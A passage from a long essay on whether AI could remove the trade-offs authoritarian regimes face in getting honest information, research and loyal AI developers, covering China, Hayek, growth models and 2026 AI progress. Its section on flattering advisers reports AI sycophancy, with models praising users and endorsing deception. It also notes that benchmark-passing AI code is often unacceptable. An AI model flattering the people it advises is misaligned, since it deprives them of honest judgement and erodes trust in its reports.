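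Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country. That was below the average for the national campaign against corruption, which had disciplined over 1.4 million people, or about 14,000 for every 1% of the country. Researchers told Chen that they had chosen poor and remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials. Even so, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua had turned the system off. Elsewhere, officials questioned its right to read sensitive databases, because no law authorized a computer to do so. Some objections may have been sincere, since the system was also bad at explaining why it flagged someone, and investigators had to check its results.

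Beijing is still pursuing the idea, and new guidelines encourage the use of AI to find corruption in public bidding, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several of his projects, and they found that he had taken bribes from bidders. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes the wider use of tools such as DeepSeek in China's anti-corruption campaign. Bidding produces uniform records, and Beijing can choose which officials to examine.

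Machines seem to give rulers true reports when the quantity is physical and the ruler wants to know it. The air monitors met both conditions. In 1959 grain was as measurable as dust, but Mao did not want to hear that there was less grain. Beijing had built a network to learn of outbreaks early, but somebody had to decide what counted as a case, and local officials in Wuhan wrote a definition that kept the number low. Corruption is harder still to report accurately because the people under investigation may control the data and be able to turn the system off.

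### How a ruler ends up in a bubble

A ruler can also rationally choose poor advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends their earlier model of dictators and viziers to show how this habit grows. The ruler is sometimes vulnerable and doesn't know when. He can adopt a safe policy, which he would rather avoid when he isn't vulnerable, and he falls only if he is vulnerable and has not adopted it. As in the earlier model, an able adviser is more likely to betray the ruler, here by falsely telling him that he isn't vulnerable.

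A ruler who kills or jails his opponents faces fewer challenges, but anyone who overthrows him has more reason to kill him, since he would be dangerous if he returned. Because he has more to lose from being overthrown, he comes to value loyalty more than competence.

In an invented example, suppose the ruler is vulnerable one year in ten and the safe policy lowers the ruler's payoff by 1. The able adviser judges correctly 99% of the time but conceals one danger in five. The mediocre adviser is right 90% of the time and never lies.

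| Adviser | Chance of falling each year | Chance of adopting the safe policy | Average yearly cost if a fall costs 5 | Average yearly cost if a fall costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 2.1% | 8.8% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre | 1.0% | 18% | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A ruler who could retire quietly after losing power might put that loss at 5, and would choose the able adviser. A ruler who expects to be executed might put it at 20, and would choose the mediocre adviser, even though that adviser is wrong ten times as often as the able one.

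Egorov and Sonin argue that this ruler then gets bad advice on everything, even matters on which nobody has a motive to betray him. They point out that Putin gave high office to seven of his former bodyguards, and that before invading Ukraine in 2022 he ignored experts who did not fully support the war. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov says Putin's economic policies were relatively sound in his first term. He thinks China avoided the spiral for a time by changing its president every decade, and that Xi may now be entering it.

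The examples illustrate the theory but do not test it, because Egorov and Sonin chose regimes that had already made terrible mistakes. They acknowledge that the United States, a democracy, invaded Iraq in 2003 after badly underestimating the cost of the aftermath. Francisco Franco brought competent reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, after almost two decades in power, but he had greatly reduced repression by then.

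If an AI adviser judged correctly 99% of the time and never lied, the average cost in the table would fall from 0.19 to 0.11 for the ruler who could retire, and from 0.38 to 0.13 for the one who expected to be executed. In this model, the most repressive rulers would gain the most from such an adviser. The calculation does not account for the people who run the AI.

### Hayek's argument against planning

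Friedrich Hayek argued that even perfectly honest officials could not tell a ruler everything he would need to run an economy. He wrote in 1945 that such knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" (quoted in *Crowd Capital in Governance Contexts*, 2017). *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) sets out the rest of his reasoning. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words. Circumstances also change so fast that a planner would always react too late. Prices solve this by compressing what everyone knows into a number. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. He thought this works only with competition and private property.

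Faster computers help with the delay but not with tacit knowledge, which machine learning can help with. A mechanic may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to say how he knows, but a model can learn the same skill from recordings of pumps that later broke. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) treats this ability to learn tacit knowledge as the main difference between AI and earlier automation. A firm with enough computing power can also apply the model to every pump it owns, while a mechanic can listen to only one at a time.

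Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, conclude that AI will tend to centralise decisions. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, summarises their reasoning: AI lets headquarters acquire the tacit knowledge of local managers and process enough information to coordinate them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely in line with this. They also warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation. Firms are an imperfect guide to states, however, because even the largest firm buys steel and hires engineers at market prices, which a state that planned the whole economy would have abolished.

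Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), accept that AI may get better at aggregating information, but they argue that markets also draw it out. A shopper who can't explain what she wants reveals it when she chooses among real products at real prices. A stronger version of the argument is that the information does not exist until she chooses. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of buying a house, where neither the buyer nor anyone else could have known what the buyer would decide until the moment of decision. Goldstein and Salib add that even a planner with all the information could not improve on a well-functioning market without making somebody worse off.

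Their reply is strongest for new products, because AI has no past choices to learn from. It is weaker for familiar goods, because a state could let people choose in its own shops, vary the prices and have AI learn from the results, though it would then be running something close to a market. Sensors could also reveal how many hours a factory's machines run, which Soviet managers used to hide. But workers have less reason to acquire knowledge if they know that headquarters will take it over, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect centralisation to weaken the incentive to invest in skills.

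Hayek's argument is against central planning, but an authoritarian ruler doesn't have to plan the whole economy. China's government allows markets for most goods and sees the same prices as everyone else. For such a regime, AI would matter mainly in decisions the state makes, such as which industries to fund, where it would still depend on what officials and firms report.

### Advisers that flatter

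Like courtiers, today's AI models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, a fault researchers call sycophancy. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to praise users excessively, even for bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

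Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who had talked to a flattering model about a quarrel became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. If a ruler reacts the same way, his staff will notice which answers please him and choose a model that gives those answers.

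Some governments have begun to consult AI at the highest level. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers inherit their positions, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. Its advice is not public, so outsiders can't tell how frank it is. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. If a chatbot gives him bad advice, Swedish newspapers and opposition parties can point it out, but a ruler who has silenced his critics has fewer ways to find out.

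A ruler could test an AI adviser for flattery by asking about a planned invasion without revealing who he was, then asking again as if he opposed it, and comparing the answers. He could repeat this a hundred times, whereas a general would soon guess the purpose. The test wouldn't catch false information, though. If intelligence officers had wrongly reported that the neighbouring country's people would welcome his soldiers, a model that relied on those reports would repeat the error even if it didn't flatter him. Officials can also use AI to make the false figures in their reports more consistent with one another.

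The ruler would have to want such a test. To remove Peng Dehuai, Mao had to denounce him in front of party leaders who had all heard Peng's warning. If a model produced the same warning, a ruler could replace it in an afternoon without anyone else needing to know about the warning.

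## Can AI do the research that independent people used to do?

A ruler who gets accurate figures from every province still needs new weapons, medicines and industrial methods. The people best able to invent them have often wanted freedoms he would rather not grant. Whether automating research would let him do without these people depends on how effort produces ideas and whether some of that effort has to be human.

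### The ideas equation

Economists treat new ideas as something that researchers produce with the help of ideas they already have. Charles Jones set out the standard equation in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is research labour and A is the stock of existing ideas. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find, so doubling the stock of ideas less than doubles the number of new ones each year.

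Suppose λ and β are both 1. The number of new ideas then depends only on the number of researchers. A country with 100 ideas and 5 researchers finds 5 new ideas in a year, so its stock of ideas grows by 5%. Once it has 200 ideas, the same 5 researchers produce growth of only 2.5%, and it needs 10 researchers to get back to 5%. Real industries behave roughly like this. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

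Political control reduces L, because some scientists emigrate or go to prison and others avoid risky subjects. In the same example, a country whose research labour grew steadily but was always 40% smaller than it could have been would end up with 40% fewer ideas, though its ideas would still grow as fast in the long run. A ruler might accept this lag, particularly if he can copy foreign discoveries.

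With AI, a country can add to its research labour by buying chips, which is much faster than raising and educating physicists. Some of the ideas AI finds are about AI itself, and these make it a better researcher, so it finds more of them. If this feedback loop were strong enough, progress in AI would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

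Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI developers are to self-sustaining progress, using an index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the American company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since February 2025. That is a compounded gain of about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerated, but also that the gain per point is rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of them add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

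If acceleration became self-sustaining, a small handicap would matter far more. The leader would improve faster because it was ahead, so the controlled country would fall further behind every year instead of staying a fixed proportion behind.

### Substitutes or complements

So far this section has treated an hour of AI work as equal to an hour of human work. The effect of political control depends heavily on whether that is true. Suppose a country's people could supply 1 unit of research effort and control cuts this to 0.6.

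If AI can do everything the people do, total research is the simple average of the AI and human inputs. With 1 unit of AI, losing scientists to political control lowers total research from 1 to 0.8, a loss of 20%. With 100 units of AI, it lowers total research from 50.5 to 50.3, a loss of 0.4%.

If people and AI each need the other, the harmonic mean is a better description. For human effort H and AI effort M it is 2HM / (H + M), which can never be more than twice the smaller input. Suppose control cuts human effort from 1 to 0.6. With 1 unit of AI, the mean falls from 1 to 0.75, a loss of 25%. With 100 units, it falls from 1.98 to 1.19, a loss of about 40%. Here abundant AI increases the loss from control, because human effort is the only scarce input.

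Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure where a real activity lies between these cases. It is high when one input easily replaces another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI who cite an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing. Nobody has a comparable figure for scientists and AI.

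| How human and AI effort combine | Elasticity | Loss from control with 1 unit of AI | Loss with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | infinite | 20% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 23% | 23% |
| As workers and machines do in American factories | 0.7 | 24% | 37% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 25% | 40% |

Even with the harmonic mean, the controlled country's research rises from 0.75 units to 1.19. That would satisfy a ruler who only wants a richer country, but not one who wants to keep up with a freer rival, because the rival's research rises from 1 unit to 1.98.

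Many economists expect some human contribution to remain essential for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the steps that depend on people weak links, and notes that people must still decide "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". Suppose AI did 90% of the steps in a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The project would go ten times as fast. If political control cut human effort to 60% of its former level, the project would go only six times as fast, which is still a 40% loss. The loss would disappear only when AI took over the last human step.

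Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue from American data that weak links will limit any explosion in growth. Past automation may be a poor guide, though, because no earlier machine could take on new kinds of intellectual work from one year to the next. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the answer depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are, all of which could differ between cancer drugs and software.

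Research may be limited by computing power rather than by people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether computing power can replace researchers' thinking. One version of their model suggested that it can. Another, which accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, suggested that both are necessary. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive.

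A shortage of equipment is politically much easier for a ruler to tolerate than a shortage of independent people. It can also hide how much research is lost by controlling those people. If chips for experiments are a third input to the harmonic mean, and the country has only 0.1 units of them alongside 100 units of AI, cutting human effort from 1 to 0.6 reduces research output by only about 6%, because the chip shortage limits output much more. China's AI developers are short of chips now. If they ever had enough, political control might reduce their output more than it seems to today.

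The example also treats human effort as a single quantity. If AI did most of the work, the essential work left to humans might need only a few thousand people instead of a few million, and a ruler could indulge them, as Stalin did his physicists. Losing them would be very damaging, but he could keep them happy without relaxing his control over everyone else.

### What AI research had achieved by late 2026

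The most impressive results have come from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was found with AI in November.

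Famous successes don't show how much faster discovery has become overall. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) plotted public records of discoveries up to August to look for a change of pace, and found a sharp acceleration in software security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly, so many of the new finds may be minor.

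The researchers thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but this was hard to measure. Submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. The researchers saw no clear change in seven long-running records of algorithmic progress, including the strength of the best open-source chess engine and the time needed to train a small language model. Some of this has since changed. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI in October, that multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. AI companies may also have made discoveries that they keep secret.

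A recent case in biology shows how hard it can be to separate AI's contribution from people's. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but he thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

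AI also does much of the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, according to company figures from May 2026 collected in the *Recursive R&D Atlas*. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Counting lines tends to overstate AI's contribution, however. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

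In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that may show the effect on AI progress itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model, before its developers train it for particular tasks, predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

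This apparent acceleration may be the delayed effect of human work rather than research speeding itself up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research all at once. The measure also covers only part of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

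### Work that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, so it works best where a computer can check the answer. This helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, programming and finding security flaws. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

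In METR's usual tests, the length of task that leading models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people, has doubled about every four months. In November, METR reported on tasks that need more judgement, including some that matter for automating AI research. When models had to design new ways of testing AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

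| Research task | How people check the result | AI's performance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving or disproving a conjecture | A computer can verify a formal proof | Has settled famous open problems |
| Finding a security flaw | Run the attack | Sharp rise in discoveries |
| Speeding up an algorithm | Time it | Some records, with no general acceleration by August |
| Designing a useful test of AI | Ask experienced researchers | No useful designs in METR's trial |
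| Judging a philosophical argument | Compare with careful human readers | Worse than people |

Real projects mix the two kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, AI was forecast to complete tasks 33 times as long as those it managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it managed at Google.

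The gap can narrow, however. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design work, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for its new model. These projects can't be scored with a simple automatic test, but they are still easier to judge than a new direction in science because clients usually specify what they want.

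The division matters for dictatorships because Soviet research split along much the same line, doing well on bombers and badly on wheat breeding. AI has so far advanced fastest on problems with clear tests, where political control was already doing the least damage. It will bring a regime more successes of that kind, but it has done less to make up for the losses elsewhere.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks the lowest apples first, which stand for the easiest research problems. Free and controlled countries can both buy such agents. The free country then has more people to work on the harder problems that remain, until someone builds a more capable agent.

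### Choosing problems and running experiments

Much of the human contribution to recent discoveries came before the AI started work. Erdős and others spent decades deciding which questions were worth asking, and METR's researchers note that generic instructions to an AI can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. They quote Anthropic's account of an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Seeing why the question mattered in 1859 had taken a great deal of mathematical knowledge.

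Even without independent researchers to choose questions, a regime can use AI to work on questions chosen in freer countries. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems, and many questions about diseases, materials and engineering are also public. The regime would have a harder time with questions that arise from observing conditions in its own society, such as why young people are leaving a province, because the people best placed to ask them may be afraid to.

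AI may also learn to choose what to research. Anthropic compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers made within AI research projects that somebody had already set up. By April 2026 its best model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. It is harder to train a model to choose what a laboratory should work on for the next ten years, because it may take ten years to find out whether the choice was right, which is too long for any training method. Cunningham and colleagues list this "lack of taste" among the reasons that human labour could remain a bottleneck. They also cite one study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both the ideas and their execution.

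Research done by AI still depends on experiments. Claude's agents could search DNA databases in less than a day, but in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did, and finding out takes cells, chemicals and time. Research on AI also needs experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of its models used only about 10%.

Technicians don't need political freedom to run an experiment, and robots could do some of their work. But failures have to be reported truthfully. Lysenko's farm managers had every reason to report that his seed treatments had worked. Instruments that send readings straight to an AI could bypass people with such incentives, as China's automatic air monitors did. This would work well for a chemical reaction in a sealed vessel, but much less well for a field trial spread over thousands of farms, where people still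 have to plant, weed and decide which plots count.

### An AI trained in 1633

Frey doubts that AI could supply unwelcome ideas that contradict what everyone believes. He argues that a language model trained in 1633 would have reproduced the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and that one trained on nineteenth-century books would have reproduced the belief that people could not fly.

Frey's evidence was that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. A leaner method, which searched for short programs that solve the puzzles, scored over 20%. These figures were already out of date when his essay appeared in September 2025, because OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 76% on the original puzzles in December 2024. By mid-2026 the best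 models were solving close to 90% of FrontierMath's hardest problems. The 5% score is therefore no longer evidence of what AI can't do, though Frey was right that size alone would not be enough, since much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length.

His historical example is Galileo, whom the Inquisition convicted in 1633 for defending the idea that the Earth moves. A model that only imitated the books of the time would probably have reproduced the Inquisition's view, which was also the view in most of the books. But the books also included works by Copernicus and Kepler. If engineers had then rewarded the model for predicting where the planets would appear, it would have moved towards the theory of Kepler, whose tables had correctly forecast that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631.

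Even so, good predictions would not have settled whether the Earth moves. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets go round the Sun and the Sun goes round the Earth, which puts every planet in the same place in the sky as Copernicus's arrangement does. The most direct evidence that the Earth moves is a tiny yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars, which astronomers first measured reliably in the 1830s. For two centuries before that, people had to develop the idea without being able to check it this way.

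Today's AI can contradict accepted opinion when its answer can be checked. Many mathematicians expected the unit distance conjecture to be true, and the model that disproved it had learned its mathematics from their writing. Anyone competent could follow the proof, so it did not need a committee's approval. Frey's claim is therefore wrong as a general rule about machines that learn from text. It may still hold where an idea can't be tested for many years, and a government that wants new physics or biology would sometimes have to support such an idea until then.

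Nobody knows whether AI could do this, because nobody has run the experiment properly. Researchers could, for example, train a model only on texts written before 1900 and test whether it could work out relativity from the evidence physicists had then. It would be difficult to keep every later hint out of the training data. Success would be strong evidence against Frey, but failure would be weaker evidence for him, because most physicists of 1900 did not discover relativity either.

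### Rival teams of AI researchers

A government could try to get disagreement by ordering it. It could set up a hundred teams of AI researchers, tell some of them to assume that the accepted theory is wrong, and reward whichever team makes the best discovery. Exploration in Frey's sense depends on variety, and AIs are much easier to multiply than people.

The value of running a hundred AI research teams depends on how different they are. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. If their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If all the teams are copies of one model and make the same choices, the chance is still 1%. If they run on five different models, and copies of the same model make the same choices, it is about 5%.

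Real copies would fall somewhere in between. Engineers can vary their instructions, give them different data, make their answers more random and stop them from reading one another's results. But copies of one model have the same gaps in their training, and telling a copy to disagree doesn't fill them. Using several models from different developers would be better. China has a number of developers, but if American accusations are right, some of them train on the answers of the same American models, which would make the Chinese models more alike.

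AI may be making human research more uniform. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed papers on the preprint server arXiv and found that titles and abstracts in artificial intelligence had become more alike since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures. The similarity may come more from a shift in topics than from the use of AI tools, because a growing share of these papers were about language models, and papers on the same topic tend to use the same words. Brand's findings are a reason for caution about expecting diverse research from AI, but they don't measure how diverse AI-generated research is.

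A ruler has less to fear politically from rival AI teams than from rival scientists. An unorthodox biologist may have students, friends and a reputation abroad, and may become a prominent dissident, as the physicist Andrei Sakharov did. An AI team with an unorthodox theory of heredity has no followers, so a ruler can let it work without fearing that it will lead to political opposition. Where he fears the scientists rather than their ideas, he could therefore tolerate far more scientific dissent than Stalin did. This is probably the best argument that AI could weaken the trade-off even in open-ended research. It doesn't apply where the idea itself is the threat, such as an honest estimate of famine deaths. The ruler would also still need to trust the people who run the AI teams.

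The AI teams' lack of independence would also be a disadvantage for the ruler. Lysenko's opponents did not give up when the party ruled against them. In 1955 about 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter to the party leadership attacking his work, and physicists later sheltered geneticists in the institute that had built the atomic bomb. An AI team can't look for another patron, so if the ministry that pays for it decides that genetics is bourgeois, the research stops immediately. But a government that changed its mind could restart the research in a day by reloading the models and data, whereas Soviet genetics needed years to recover from the loss of its teachers.

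Someone must also decide which team has done the best work. In a market, as Goldstein and Salib describe it, firms that innovate make profits and firms that stagnate are replaced, and no official has to recognise the better idea beforehand. A ministry can imitate this where results are easy to check, by giving more computing to the team with the fastest chip or the most accurate missile. But to judge a new theory of how cells age, it would have to rely on somebody's opinion for years. Chinese social scientists already shift their research towards that of a new department head almost as soon as he takes office. AI teams whose funding depended on an official's ratings could adapt to his taste much faster, and even a large number of teams would then produce variations on what he already thought.

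## Can a regime control its AI developers and models without weakening them?

Even if AI systems do the research, the people who build those systems can emigrate. Most builders of frontier models have been independent innovators with job offers abroad, so a regime might face the same trade-off with them. It could import AI instead, but it would then depend on foreigners. Either way, it will want the model to avoid forbidden subjects, which could make the model worse at permitted ones.

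### DeepSeek after its success

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund, which did not have the state's favour. The fund trades by algorithm, and regulators tightened the rules for such funds in early 2024, when share prices were falling and small investors blamed the funds. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), and Liang kept control, as Li (2026) reports in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. In October it raised nearly $16 billion more from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

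State investors can have influence out of proportion to their stakes. In 2021 a state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. But state investment has not obviously held AI labs back. Z.AI took investment from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in 2025 and is still one of the leading Chinese developers.

The best evidence that official pressure has slowed an AI laboratory is a Financial Times report from August 2025. According to the report, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the launch came months late. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the officials were trying to escape American export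 controls, not to restrain DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A regime that wants to be free of foreign suppliers may have to accept such delays even if it trusts its engineers.

### Permission to travel

China has long controlled the passports of academics and managers of state companies, and it has now extended these controls to private AI firms. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some firms asked top researchers to hand over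 their passports.

Nobody has published the list of people whose travel China restricts. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, reports that it includes founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether they are chosen by seniority or by role. In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Relatives carry few trade secrets, so the rule for them looks like a way to make sure the executives come back.

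China has since written its informal travel restrictions into law. Outbound investment rules in effect since 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September the government has also been able to stop people from leaving if it decides they endanger "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian points out in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

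The best-known case is Manus, which makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders moved the company to Singapore in July 2025, and by the end of the year its subscriptions were bringing in $100 million a year. In December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China's planning agency opened a security review in January (*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*). In March the authorities called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China, while their former staff kept working at Meta's Singapore office (Quartz 2026, citing Reuters). On 27 April the agency blocked the purchase in a one-line statement that did not name Meta (Chan, Leung and Chan 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*).

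Moving a company's headquarters abroad did not put its founders beyond Beijing's reach, although earlier technology firms had often registered offshore and taken foreign money with little official objection.

### What the controls have cost

Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the decision would discourage the Chinese AI industry. This is plausible but hard to verify, because founders who decide not to start a company leave no record. Investment has not stopped, since DeepSeek's two funding rounds came after the decision. Founders can also cash out by listing in Hong Kong, as Z.AI and MiniMax did. Those who wanted to sell to an American company have lost the most.

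The release record also shows no slowdown. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, two months after the travel limits became public. But a laboratory plans a model long before its release, so any harm from the limits would appear later, and the chip shortage would make it hard to identify.

Travel bans can also push people to leave before the bans apply to them. For example, a hypothetical engineer values a career in China at 100 and one abroad at 95. She thinks there is a 30% chance that in five years a career abroad will be worth 130, perhaps because politics at home has become worse. If she can leave at any time, staying is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 130 = 109, and leaving now is worth 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 130 = 105.5, so she stays. If she would lose the right to leave by succeeding at home, staying is worth only 100, so she leaves now.

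Bloomberg's September report warned that the travel limits may force specialists with global ambitions to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China. Those who leave tend to stay abroad. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing research in the United States in 2025. However, that group left before the travel limits existed, and nobody has yet counted departures since.

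A travel ban also deprives a regime of what its engineers would have learned on their trips. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore who expects famous scientists and founders to keep moving, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. He says that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the know-how that people pick up by working together. Chinese researchers read American papers within hours, but leading American laboratories now publish much less about how they train their models.

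These measures are much milder than Russia's treatment of its hypersonics experts. The Chinese engineers keep their jobs, high pay and large budgets, and Beijing has not put them on trial for attending conferences. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, and China currently uses both.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

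Democracies also put pressure on their AI companies. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

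The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any ruler could make the same argument, because a company that can change a model after delivery has power over whoever relies on it.

Anthropic publicly set conditions, sued, won in one court and went on releasing leading models. But Xiao and Ji had no comparable way to contest the order that kept them in China. If engineers value being able to refuse, this difference gives the United States an advantage in hiring them, though the appeals ruling reduces it.

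### Buying AI from abroad

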